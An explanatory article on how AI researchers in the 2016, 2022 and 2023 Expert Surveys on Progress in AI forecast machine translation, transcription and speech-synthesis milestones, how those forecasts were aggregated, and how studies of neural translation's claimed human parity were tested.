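# Survey forecasts for machine translation and speech milestones, and when they were met

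## What did the surveys ask about translation and speech?

The Expert Surveys on Progress in AI ask AI researchers to estimate when machines will be able to do particular tasks. Five of the tasks concern human language. Three of these are translating text, transcribing speech and reading text aloud. The other two are harder and involve learning to translate a new language, one from a single parallel text and one from subtitled films. Each task, as worded in the survey, is called a milestone. The wording of the five milestones has stayed essentially the same since the first survey in 2016, so forecasts from different years can be compared with what machines later did.

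Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the first survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The main results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on both rounds.

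| Survey | Answers collected | Researchers contacted | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | 1,634 authors from the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | about 4,271 authors from NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October | authors from six venues in 2022, at 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |

NIPS (renamed NeurIPS in 2018) and ICML are two of the main machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that its organisers could survey only about half of the conference authors, because they had split them at random with another survey team. For the 2023 survey, the organisers added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and offered each respondent $50 after a pilot in which payment raised the response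 rate. These are general venues, so a respondent who forecast the transcription milestone may never have worked on speech.

For 2023, AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, though 95% of those people reached the end; in 2022 only 73% did. Grace and colleagues compared their 15% response rate with an older analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median of 26% but a rate nearer 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. The 2016 team also looked up public information on a sample of researchers who had not replied, and found that respondents were somewhat more junior, with an average of 8.6 years in the field against 11.1. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than others, and this group has tended to expect general human-level AI sooner. If that tendency extends to language tasks, the surveys' dates for them may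 be slightly late, but neither paper tests this for the translation and speech milestones.

Far fewer people estimated each date than took the surveys, because each respondent received only four tasks, chosen at random from 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. In 2016, 42 people estimated a date for the translation milestone, 33 for transcription, 43 for reading aloud, 38 for subtitled films and 35 for the single parallel text. In 2023, each task received around 250 estimates.

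Grace and colleagues kept every 2016 task in the later rounds, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. A respondent in 2023 who believed that machines could already translate well enough had to answer with a very short wait or a very high probability. In 2022, AI Impacts asked only for people's "current best guesses". AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

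### The five milestones

A translation or speech milestone needs to define who the machine is compared with, who judges the comparison, and what material is covered. Some of the survey questions give these details more fully than others.

| Milestone | Human comparator | Judge | Material and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | someone "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation" | none | "most types of text", "most popular languages" |
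| Transcription | "a typical human" | none | "a variety of accents in a noisy environment" |
| Reading aloud | "a voice actor" | "an expert listener" | "a written passage" |
| Translation from one parallel text | "a team of human experts" | none | a difficult, newly discovered language, into English |
| Speech translation from subtitled films | none | none | speech in a new language |

The machine's translations have to be only "about as good" as those of an untrained bilingual, such as the grown child of immigrants who helps a parent with a letter from the tax office. That person gets the meaning across, with some clumsy phrasing and perhaps a mistranslated legal term. The milestone is demanding because it covers "most" types of text, though it doesn't specify how many that is. A system that handles news, email and manuals but translates poetry badly would presumably pass, whereas one that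 also fails on contracts and medical leaflets might not.

It is also unclear which languages count. "Most popular languages" could mean the majority of popular languages or the languages with the most speakers. The question gives Czech, Chinese and Arabic as examples of difficult languages that count, and Czech has only about ten million native speakers, so the intended list is probably long. It still leaves out most low-resource languages, which have little text or recorded speech available for training. Hausa is hard to classify because it has tens of millions of speakers but comparatively little training text.

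For transcription, the system is compared with an ordinary listener, who need not be a professional. But the wording doesn't specify how loud the noise is or how well the listener knows the accents. A Glaswegian will transcribe another Glaswegian recorded in a crowded pub better than a visitor from Texas will, and both will do better if they can replay the recording. So the same system could beat one reasonable version of the typical human and lose to another.

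Reading aloud is the only milestone that specifies who judges the result. The machine has to produce a recording that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener". The wording doesn't define "expert", which could mean a casting director, a phonetician or an engineer who builds synthetic voices. It also doesn't specify the length of the passage, and a two-sentence weather report gives a listener far less to go on than a chapter of a novel with dialogue. A system that worked only in English would meet the milestone as worded.

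The two remaining milestones involve learning from little material. In one, the machine translates a text from a newly discovered language "using a single other document in both languages". The question compares this document to the Rosetta Stone, whose parallel Greek and Egyptian inscriptions helped scholars decipher hieroglyphs. Respondents had to assume that every word of the new text appears in the parallel document, so the machine would only have to work out the grammar, match words across the two versions, and choose between senses of a word. The standard, a team of experts, is nominally the highest of the five, since such a team can spend months on a text like this.

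The film milestone sets no standard of quality. The machine must learn to translate an unfamiliar spoken language from "unlimited films with subtitles in the new language", and it may also train on the usual data for other languages. The wording leaves unclear whether the speech, the subtitles or both are in the new language. If the actors speak the new language and the subtitles are in English, the films amount to a very large collection of speech paired with translations. If the actors speak English and the subtitles are in the new language, the films contain the new language only in writing. If both are in the new language, the only link to any other language is what happens on the screen, which makes the problem far harder. Respondents may therefore have given dates for different tasks.

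AI Impacts tested its questions on people who explained, as they answered, what they thought each one meant. That probably removed some misunderstandings, but the questions still leave plenty of room for interpretation.

### What "feasible" means

Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, not when a product or published result would appear. The survey defined a task as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a ...". AI Impacts used this definition in both forms of the question, one asking for probabilities by fixed dates and the other for dates at fixed probabilities. It also told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to do the work.

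A milestone can therefore be met before anybody has built the system. Suppose a laboratory demonstrates a qualifying transcription system in March 2018, after eight months of work with methods and data it already had. The task was feasible by July 2017 at the latest, and may have been feasible earlier if the laboratory could have started sooner but had other priorities. A demonstration gives the latest possible date for a milestone, which was actually met some unknown time before.

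The absence of a product is much weaker evidence. A company may hold back a good synthetic voice for fear of fraud, or sell a cheap transcription model because its customers will not pay for the best one. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that outdo people at every task and do so "more cheaply than human workers". The language milestones have no such condition, so a slow and expensive system would count.

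Under this definition, nobody can observe feasibility directly. Someone has to judge what a well-funded laboratory could have done in a year had it tried, and people who disagree about how hard the last few errors are to remove will disagree about when the milestone became feasible. A system's failure shows that the milestone was not yet feasible only if there is reason to think that another year of well-funded work would have failed too.

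### Why the bars differ in height

If the reading milestone were worded like the translation milestone, a machine would only need to read about as well as a literate adult with no training in performance. If the translation milestone were worded like the reading milestone, an expert would have to be unable to tell the machine's translation from a skilled professional's. Each reworded task would have a very different date from the task respondents were actually given.

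Reading aloud has the most demanding standard of the three main milestones, because a skilled listener must be unable to tell the synthetic voice from a skilled human reader. Listeners might enjoy a synthetic narrator as much as a human one, or more, but it would still fail the milestone as written if they could recognise it by its too-regular breathing.

The transcription question compares the machine with an unskilled person in conditions where unskilled people make many mistakes. Noise and unfamiliar accents make the task harder for the machine, but they also lower the human score it has to reach. The translation question sets a similarly modest human standard. The difficulty there is covering enough languages and kinds of text, and success in one language pair is only a small part of that.

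Short summaries of the surveys tend to leave out these differences. The abstract of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists translating languages among activities in which researchers expected AI to "outperform humans", but the researchers had forecast when AI would translate about as well as an amateur.

### Measuring transcripts, voices and translations

None of the milestones includes a test, so evidence on whether machines have met them has to come from the measures that speech and translation researchers use in their own work.

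For transcription the usual measure is the word error rate. A careful human transcript serves as the reference, and a program lines up the machine's transcript against it and counts three kinds of mistake: wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions). The rate is the total divided by the number of words in the reference:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

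If a machine transcribes the ten-word sentence "the train to Leeds leaves from platform nine at noon" as "the train Leeds leaves from platform five at about noon", it has made three errors: it dropped "to", replaced "nine" with "five" and added "about". Its word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure weighs all three errors equally, although only the wrong platform number would make a passenger miss the train. Because added words count as errors, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

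Researchers compare a machine with a person by giving both the same recordings and scoring both against the same reference transcript. When the gap is small, scoring details matter, such as whether "gonna" for "going to" counts as an error, or whether leaving out an "um" counts as deleting a word. The choice of person matters more, since a professional with time to check will have a lower error rate than the typical human described in the milestone.

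Synthetic speech has no single correct output, so researchers ask listeners to judge it. In the most common test, people rate how natural short recordings sound, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average rating is called the mean opinion score. Real human speech rarely gets a perfect 5, and scores vary with the listeners, the headphones and the other recordings in the session. A score of 4.5 therefore means little unless the same listeners also rated a human recording.

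A side-by-side preference test is more sensitive. Listeners hear a human and a synthetic version of the same sentence, in random order and without labels, and say which they prefer or by how much. An even split suggests that neither version is clearly better, but listeners may still be able to tell them apart, and the reading milestone requires that they can't. To test that, an experimenter has to ask which recording is the machine's and count the correct answers. Over 100 pairs, someone who is guessing will get between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time, so 75 correct answers are strong evidence that the listener can hear a difference, but 58 are not. With only ten pairs, a guesser gets seven or more right about one time in six, and such a small test can easily miss a real difference.

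Translation is the hardest of the three to score, because a sentence can have many good translations. Automatic scores compare the machine's output with one or more human reference translations. IBM researchers introduced the best-known score, BLEU, in 2002. It measures how many of the output's single words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and it penalizes output that is too short. Suppose the reference is "The talks collapsed on Friday". "Negotiations broke down on Friday" is a good translation, but only two of its five words are in the reference. "The talks never collapsed on Friday" reverses the meaning, yet five of its six words are in the reference. Newer automatic scores come from neural networks trained to predict human ratings. They handle paraphrase better but can still miss a serious error in a fluent sentence.

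Human judges can catch such errors if they have the skill and the time. In a quick method, people rate each translation from 0 to 100 for how well it conveys the original. In a slower one, trained translators mark every error and record its type (such as an omission or a wrong term) and its severity. One common scheme counts a minor error as one point and a major error as five, so a passage with one major and two minor errors scores 7, and lower scores are better. Untrained raters often favour fluent wording and are less likely than a translator working through the source to notice a missing "not".

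Researchers often say a system has reached human parity when raters in such a test score its output no worse than human output. The human translations in these tests usually come from professionals, but the survey's standard is an untrained bilingual, so a system that ties with professionals on a given kind of text exceeds that standard for that kind of text. If a system scores below professionals, it may still meet the standard, but only a test that includes translations by untrained bilinguals can show whether it does.

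## When did AI researchers expect these milestones?

In 2016, AI researchers as a group gave translation and transcription an even chance of being feasible by 2024. They expected reading aloud about a year later, translation from subtitled films in 2026, and translation from a single parallel text in 2033. In 2022, the typical answer for all three main milestones was 2027. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave earlier dates for all five tasks.

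Each survey asked for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents got the fixed-probabilities framing: in how many years will the task have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible? The other half got the fixed-years framing: how likely is the task to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years? (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the middle period as 25 years, but the survey question itself says 20.)

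| Milestone | 2016 aggregate: years to a 50% chance (number of answers) | 2016 medians: years to a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | 2016 medians: chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years | 2022 median: year of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 (42) | 3 / 7 / 15 | 50% / 65% / 94.5% | 2027 |
| Transcription | 7.8 (33) | 5 / 10 / 20 | 65% / 95% / 99% | 2027 |
| Reading aloud | 9 (43) | 5 / 10 / 15 | 50% / 90% / 99% | 2027 |
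| Translation from one parallel text | 16.6 (35) | 10 / 20 / 50 | 20% / 50% / 95% | 2032 |
| Speech translation from subtitled films | 10 (38) | 5 / 10 / 15 | 30% / 50% / 90% | 2028 |

The aggregate 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the other 2016 figures come from AI Impacts. The essayist Scott Alexander lists the 2022 medians in *Through a Glass Darkly*. All the 2016 forecasts are measured from the middle of that year, so the ten-year mark fell in mid-2026.

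Respondents' forecasts covered a wide range of dates, although people usually quote the 50% dates. At the median, respondents gave the translation milestone a 10% chance of being met by 2019, a 50% chance by 2023 and a 90% chance by 2031. For translation using a single parallel text, the dates were 2026, 2036 and 2066. These ranges are so wide that it is hard to prove the forecasts wrong with one date.

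### How the aggregate forecast is made

The aggregate forecast combines everyone's answers from both framings into one curve. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines it as the average of the curves fitted to each person's response, and the 2016 team used the same method.

Each respondent supplies three points. Somebody might give a task a 10% chance after 5 years, 50% after 10 and 90% after 15. The analysts then look for a smooth curve that passes as close as possible to those points, so that they can read off that person's probability for any year. They use the gamma distribution, a standard choice for waiting times:

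F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

Here t is the number of years since the survey and F(t) is the chance that the task is feasible by then. The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. The parameter k sets the curve's shape, and θ stretches it along the time axis. The constant Γ(k) makes the curve level off at 100%. The fit uses the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

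The last step is to average the heights of all the curves, year by year:

A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The 50% point is when this average reaches 50%. For transcription, the average of 33 curves reached 50% after 7.8 years.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two answers exactly but usually not three. For example, the 2016 medians for reading aloud were 5, 10 and 15 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A gamma curve that matches the 50% and 90% answers reaches 10% a little after 6 years instead of at 5. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found some much worse cases when he reanalysed the 2023 data. Where the curve could not fit all three answers, the fitting method tended to match two closely and miss the 10% or the 90% answer. But when he replaced the gamma with a flexible curve that passes through every point, the aggregate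 results hardly changed.

The choice of average mattered much more. The survey team takes the mean of everyone's probabilities. Adamczewski also tried the median, the middle person's probability. On the questions about general automation and particular jobs, the median curve started lower than the mean curve and later rose above it. A few people who expect a task very soon raise the mean in the early years, and a few who expect it very late lower the mean in later years. The same is probably true of the language milestones. If so, the early part of the mean curve overstates the probability that the typical respondent gave.

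Respondents who think a task is impossible have only a limited effect on the average curve. In the 2023 analysis, Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. A respondent who gave that answer for the parallel-text task would add nothing to the curve in any year of interest, and neither would one who expected the task to be achieved in 500 years.

### Why transcription has two dates

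The 2016 results give two dates for transcription, 2024 and 2026. The first is where the aggregate forecast reaches 50%, 7.8 years after the survey. The second is based on the median answer of ten years from people who got the fixed-probabilities framing. The 2016 paper confusingly heads its column of aggregate figures "median". AI Impacts explains that the word there refers to the 50% point on the averaged curve, not the middle respondent's answer.

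The two dates can differ even when they are calculated from the same answers. Suppose three people give transcription a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance of being feasible by 2024. The mean is 50%, so the aggregate date is 2024. But the person who answered 40% may not reach 50% until 2026, which would be the median date.

In the actual survey, the published aggregate was also shorter than the ten-year median because that median leaves out everyone who got the fixed-years framing, and those people were more optimistic about transcription. Their median estimates were a 65% chance within 10 years and a 95% chance within 20. A gamma curve through those two points reaches 50% after just under eight years, close to the published aggregate.

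Framing can't explain the whole gap between the aggregates and the medians. For reading aloud, the median time to an even chance was ten years in both groups, but the aggregate was nine. For the parallel text milestone, both medians were 20 years and the aggregate was 16.6. These earlier dates must come largely from averaging probabilities across people who disagreed.

The 2016 forecasts for the three main milestones are too close together to establish that researchers expected transcription before translation, or translation before reading aloud. Suppose respondents' probabilities for a given year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, which is plausible given the disagreement in these surveys. Adamczewski reports that, when asked in 2023 about automating a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 30% to 90%. With that standard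 deviation, the mean of 40 answers has a margin of error of about 11 points. If the average probability rises by 5 points a year around the middle of the curve, the forecast date could easily be off by two years in either direction.

### How the framing changed the answers

The two framings are logically equivalent. For example, anyone who thinks a task has an even chance of being feasible within seven years must give it at least an even chance of being feasible within ten. In practice, people asked for probabilities tended to give later forecasts than people asked for years. AI Impacts found this for most tasks and occupations in 2016, and had found it in earlier tests on online crowd workers.

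The effect is clearest for the subtitled-films task. People asked for a number of years gave a median of 10 years for a 50% chance and 15 years (2031) for a 90% chance. People asked for probabilities gave the task only a 30% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 20 years (2036).

Researchers asked under one framing gave translation a 50% chance after 7 years, and those asked under the other gave it the same chance after 10. They differed more about later years. The first group put the chance at 90% after 15 years, while the second put it at only 65% after 20. For reading aloud, the two groups agreed on when the chance would reach 50%, but one expected near-certainty after 15 years and the other after 20.

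The remaining two tasks don't fit the pattern. For transcription, people asked for probabilities were more optimistic at both 10 and 20 years. For the parallel text task, they were more optimistic at 10 years, giving a 20% chance against the other group's 10%, and the two groups agreed at 20 years. These exceptions may be due to chance, since each median rests on only about 16 to 22 people, with 33 to 43 answers per task split between two framings.

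Grace (2017) asked about 32 tasks using two framings. When asked for years, the median respondent gave 28 of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. In the other framing, only 16 tasks met that threshold. The three main language milestones met it in both framings, and the subtitled-films task met it only when respondents were asked for years. The parallel-text task was one of four that met it in neither, along with proving publishable theorems, winning a mathematics contest and writing a best-seller.

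Nobody knows for certain why the effect occurs. Respondents asked about 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that waits of that length are normal, while those given an empty box for a number of years may enter a small round number. The 2016 team found earlier reports of the effect in forecasting research, but no clear guidance on which framing gives more accurate answers, so it averaged the two. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, but there is no particular reason to think the average is what respondents really believed. Grace concluded that the guesses are "not super reliable", though better than nothing.

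### Later dates in 2022

The 2016 dates that Alexander uses match the medians from the fixed-probabilities framing, so his 2022 dates presumably come from the same framing. If so, the typical expected wait for translation fell from seven years in 2016 to five in 2022. It fell from ten years to five for transcription and reading aloud, from ten to six for subtitled films, and from 20 to ten for the parallel text.

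In the six years between forecasts, the expected wait for translation shrank by only two years, so its predicted date moved from 2023 to 2027. The predicted date for subtitling films moved two years later, and those for transcription and reading aloud each moved one year later. The date for the parallel-text milestone moved earlier, from 2036 to 2032.

Rounding alone could explain the forecasts that moved one year later. A researcher in 2022 who still expected a milestone in 2026 would have had to write "four years", and many people would write five instead. Rounding is a weaker explanation for the translation forecast, which moved four years later.

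The aggregate forecasts also moved later. Grace and colleagues found that the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 paper's main chart, and earlier dates for three. The three main language milestones are among the 18, and almost certainly among the 15, because on Alexander's medians the only charted tasks whose dates moved earlier were the two mathematics tasks and the best-seller.

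Alexander counts 45 people who took both surveys, out of about 740 respondents in 2022, so the slide mostly reflects a difference between two groups of researchers rather than people revising their own forecasts. Each 2022 respondent was given four of the 32 tasks, so at most about 90 people dated each task, and only half of them used the fixed-probabilities framing.

The forecast date may have moved later for several reasons. Researchers may have seen less progress than their predecessors expected and pushed the date back, as good forecasters would. They may have read the question more strictly. By 2022 most of them had used machine translation for years and had seen it fail, so they may have set a higher bar for "about as good as" an untrained bilingual. Or, as Alexander suspects, they may have habitually named a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year.

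The form of the question also pushes the dates later, because respondents could not say that a task had been feasible since 2019. The gamma curve has the same limit, because it starts from zero on the day of the survey. Once a milestone has been met, every new survey must therefore date it later than the last one did, even if every respondent knows when it was met. This can't be the main cause of the 2022 dates, since a median of five years means that most respondents did not think the tasks were already feasible. But it makes later surveys poorly suited to finding out when a milestone was met.

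The median forecast moved later between the surveys, so how accurate the forecasts look depends on which survey is scored. If translation became feasible in 2025, for example, the 2016 median was two years too early and the 2022 median two years too late.

### Earlier dates in 2023

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the 50% dates in the aggregate forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks. The average shift across all 32 was one year earlier. In Grace and colleagues' ranking of the tasks by size of shift, all five language milestones moved earlier, and the parallel-text milestone moved furthest of the five.

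The chart of the 2023 forecasts puts four of the five milestones in 2028 or earlier, with reading aloud first, followed by transcription, translation and subtitled films. The parallel text milestone comes later, but still within ten years of the survey. In the 2016 aggregate forecast, reading aloud was the last of the three main milestones. Its move to first place is a little surprising because it has the strictest standard of the three, although the 2016 order was uncertain.

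Grace and colleagues also tested whether the changes since 2022 were larger than chance would produce. They used only the fixed-probabilities answers and compared trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers at both ends.

| Milestone | Fall in the trimmed mean for a 50% chance, 2022 to 2023 (years) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2.7 | −2.3 to 7.6 |
| Transcription | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
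| Reading aloud | 1.9 | −0.2 to 4.0 |
| Translation from one parallel text | 2.5 | −0.7 to 5.7 |
| Speech translation from subtitled films | 2.7 | 0.8 to 4.6 |

Only transcription and subtitled films have intervals that exclude zero. The test covered 39 questions, so about two would look significant by chance if nothing had changed. The figures also appear to show changes in the expected wait rather than the expected date. Respondents answered in years from the survey, and more than a year had passed between surveys, so a fall of about one year would leave the date where it was. If so, the expected date moved about a year and a half earlier for transcription and less than a year earlier for reading aloud.

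Surveying researchers from six venues in 2023, instead of two, doesn't explain the change. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the original two conferences with those from the four added venues. The two groups' 50% dates differed by half a year for translation and by less than a fifth of a year for each of the other four language tasks. A likelier cause is the progress researchers had seen between the surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Grace and colleagues describe the period before their survey as an eventful year of broad progress.

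## Did neural machine translation match human translators before large language models?

In 2022 the median researcher surveyed expected machines to need another five years to translate as well as an untrained bilingual. Yet research teams had been reporting since 2018 that machines matched professional translators. Their reports covered news articles in a few language pairs, and researchers who repeated the comparisons more carefully usually found that professionals were still better. These results don't settle whether machines had reached the survey's milestone. An untrained bilingual is easier to match than a professional, but the milestone covered "most types of text," which includes far more than news.

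### How neural machine translation works

A neural network learns to translate from millions of sentences paired with human translations. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to those translations. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) used 36 million sentence pairs for a public English–French test in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, and sets 100 to 1,000 times larger for Google's own service. Their system replaced an older statistical method that translated phrase by phrase.

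The system first splits rare words into pieces, so that "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud". A part of the network called the encoder then turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects both the piece and the words around it. A second part, the decoder, produces the translation one piece at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every piece in its vocabulary, given the source sentence X and the pieces it has already produced. The probability of a whole translation Y is the product of these steps:

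P(Y|X) = P(y₁|X) × P(y₂|X, y₁) × … × P(yₙ|X, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The most likely first word doesn't always begin the best sentence, so the software builds several translations at once and chooses among them at the end.

The encoder and decoder are connected by attention. Before each new piece, a small network compares the decoder's current state with every source vector and gives each one a score, s. The scores become weights that add up to 1:

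weight of source piece t = exp(sₜ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_M))

The decoder then predicts the next word using the weighted sum of the source vectors. Suppose it is translating "the black cat" into French and has produced "le". If the scores are 0 for "the", 1 for "black" and 2 for "cat", the weights are 9%, 24% and 67%. The sum is mostly the vector for "cat", so "chat" becomes the likely next word, although "black" comes next in English.

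Google's 2016 encoder and decoder were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one step at a time. Each step depends on the one before, so a computer can't do them in parallel, and training is slow. The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, drops the recurrence. It also uses attention within the sentence, recalculating all the words' vectors at once, each as a weighted mix of them all. In *Transforming machine translation*, Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020) describe how their English–Czech system, CUBBITT, handled a sentence about a gun. The network linked "magazine" strongly to "gun" and chose the Czech word for an ammunition magazine over the word for a periodical. They say that transformers train in days on a single machine, compared with months on a cluster of processors for recurrent networks. A transformer's decoder still produces its output one piece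 at a time.

Developers also used text that nobody had translated, through a method called back-translation. To train an English-to-Czech system, they have a machine translate genuine Czech news into English and add the resulting pairs to the training data. The English contains mistakes, but the system still learns to write more natural Czech because the Czech text is natural. Both CUBBITT and the Microsoft system described below relied on this method.

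These systems translated each sentence on its own, without using the rest of the article.

### The reports of near-human quality

Wu and colleagues published their results in September 2016, a few months after the first survey. They took 500 sentences for each translation direction from Wikipedia and news sites. Raters fluent in both languages scored three translations of each sentence from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

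| Direction | Google's phrase-based system | Google's neural system | People fluent in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

The human translations scored higher in all six directions, by only 0.06 points from French to English but by almost 0.4 points in both directions between Chinese and English. The paper's abstract reports a 60% reduction in translation errors, but the table of results shows that this figure is the share of the gap between the old system and the human translators that the new system closed. The sentences were fairly simple, and the raters did not always understand them out of context.

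In March 2018, a Microsoft team claimed parity with professional translators on Chinese-to-English news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for machine and human translations. The 2,001 test sentences came from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs a competition, and the team ordered new human translations from a vendor. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English version at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system, which chose among candidates from nine neural models, averaged 69.0, compared with 68.5 for the vendor's translations and 54.1 for Google Translate.

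Those averages combine three rounds of rating on one sample of sentences. On three further samples, the human translations outscored the same system's by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, so all three results counted as parity under the team's definition. But with only about 600 ratings per system in each sample, a small human advantage could easily have gone undetected.

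CUBBITT, a system from Charles University in Prague, produced the strongest result for a machine. In WMT's 2018 competition, its English-to-Czech news translations scored significantly higher than those of a professional agency. The raters had seen only isolated sentences, so Popel and colleagues ran a new blind comparison of 53 articles in which raters could read the whole article. The raters judged meaning, fluency and overall quality separately.

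| Raters | Question | CUBBITT's sentence better | Agency's sentence better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six non-professionals | Meaning | 52% | 26% |
| | Fluency | 26% | 48% |
| | Overall | 41% | 38% |
| Six professional translators | Meaning | 49% | 33% |
| | Fluency | 23% | 64% |
| | Overall | 32% | 56% |

Every difference except the non-professionals' overall verdict was statistically significant. Both groups thought that the machine conveyed the meaning better and the agency wrote better Czech, but the professionals gave more weight to the Czech. The team also asked 15 people whether individual sentences had been translated by CUBBITT or a human. Nine of them, including three professional translators, did not do significantly better than guessing. When 16 other people took the same test with Google Translate's output, 15 could tell the difference.

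CUBBITT's advantage on meaning came partly from how the agency translated. Its translators added, dropped or shifted meaning more often than the machine did, perhaps because they thought a freer translation read better. For the 2019 competition, WMT's translation company was told not to add or remove information, and raters worked through each article in order. The human translations scored 91.2 and CUBBITT's scored 86.9.

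### Whole articles and single sentences

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, retested Microsoft's result with professional translators as raters. Each rater compared the machine translation with the vendor's human translation and chose the better one. When raters judged the meaning of isolated sentences, they preferred the machine translation 50% of the time and the human translation 41%, a difference that chance could explain. When they judged the meaning of whole articles, they preferred the human translation 52% of the time and the machine translation 37%, a statistically significant difference. They preferred the human translation for fluency in both cases.

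A rater who sees only one sentence can miss errors that the rest of the article would reveal. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an article about the Olympic shooter Zhang Binbin, who is a woman. The Chinese sentence says that Zhang spends little time with family, without a pronoun that would reveal Zhang's sex. Microsoft's system wrote "his family", and a rater with only that sentence has no reason to object. Both professional translations in the study have "her". A few words later the system switched to "their hard work", although the Chinese still refers to Zhang. Such a rater can also miss inconsistent terms. In a six-sentence article about a phone app, the system gave the app three different English names.

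Such errors were a weakness of CUBBITT too. Popel and colleagues had six people mark errors in 405 sentences, and they attributed errors to missing context in 11.7% of CUBBITT's sentences and 5.2% of the agency's. But raters who could see the context still scored CUBBITT above the agency on meaning, so judging sentences in isolation can't explain all of its advantage.

### Source texts that were already translations

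Half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were originally written in English. WMT had translated them into Chinese to build the test set, and Microsoft's system translated them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more repetitive than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) analysed the text originally written in Chinese separately from the text originally written in English. Five raters ranked the translations of 49 articles, with the neighbouring sentences in view. The human translations ranked significantly higher than Microsoft's on the original Chinese text, while the machine ranked slightly, but not significantly, higher on the text that began as English. The researchers found the same pattern in Microsoft's own crowd ratings, where the human translations had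 a statistically significant lead of about 5 points out of 100 on original Chinese text. Microsoft's parity result therefore depended partly on the text that began as English, which was the easier half of the test.

This criticism doesn't apply to CUBBITT's retest, which used articles written in English.

### Who did the rating

Toral and colleagues also compared two professional translators with three bilingual researchers who had no translation qualifications. They converted the raters' rankings into scores similar to chess ratings. The human translations scored 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's among the professionals and 0.38 points higher among the researchers, and only the professionals' gap was significant. The professionals also agreed with one another more often. With five raters, personal taste could explain some of these differences. In the retest on isolated sentences, professional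 raters had found no significant difference in meaning, so skilled raters apparently need context as well.

In a much larger Google study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators marked every error in translations from WMT's 2020 competition, with the full article in view. A major error usually added five points, so lower scores are better. From English to German, two ordinary human translations averaged 0.75 and 0.91 points per segment (roughly a sentence), and the best machine translation averaged 2.02. From Chinese to English, the two human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine translation averaged 5.03.

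The biggest change from the competition's Chinese-to-English ranking was the position of the human translation. WMT's crowd workers had rated only one human translation and put it last of nine, but the professionals placed it above every machine. The best machine system was the same in both rankings. The crowd workers also had a harder job, because they compared each output with another English translation instead of the Chinese original, so we can't tell how much of the human translation's rise was due to the raters' skill. From English to German, where the raters were researchers and translators, the original ranking had already put one of three human translations first. But it had put another last, a version that linguists had deliberately reworded as freely as they could. The professionals rated that version above all the machines. Raters in a hurry may prefer a literal translation because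 it is easier to check.

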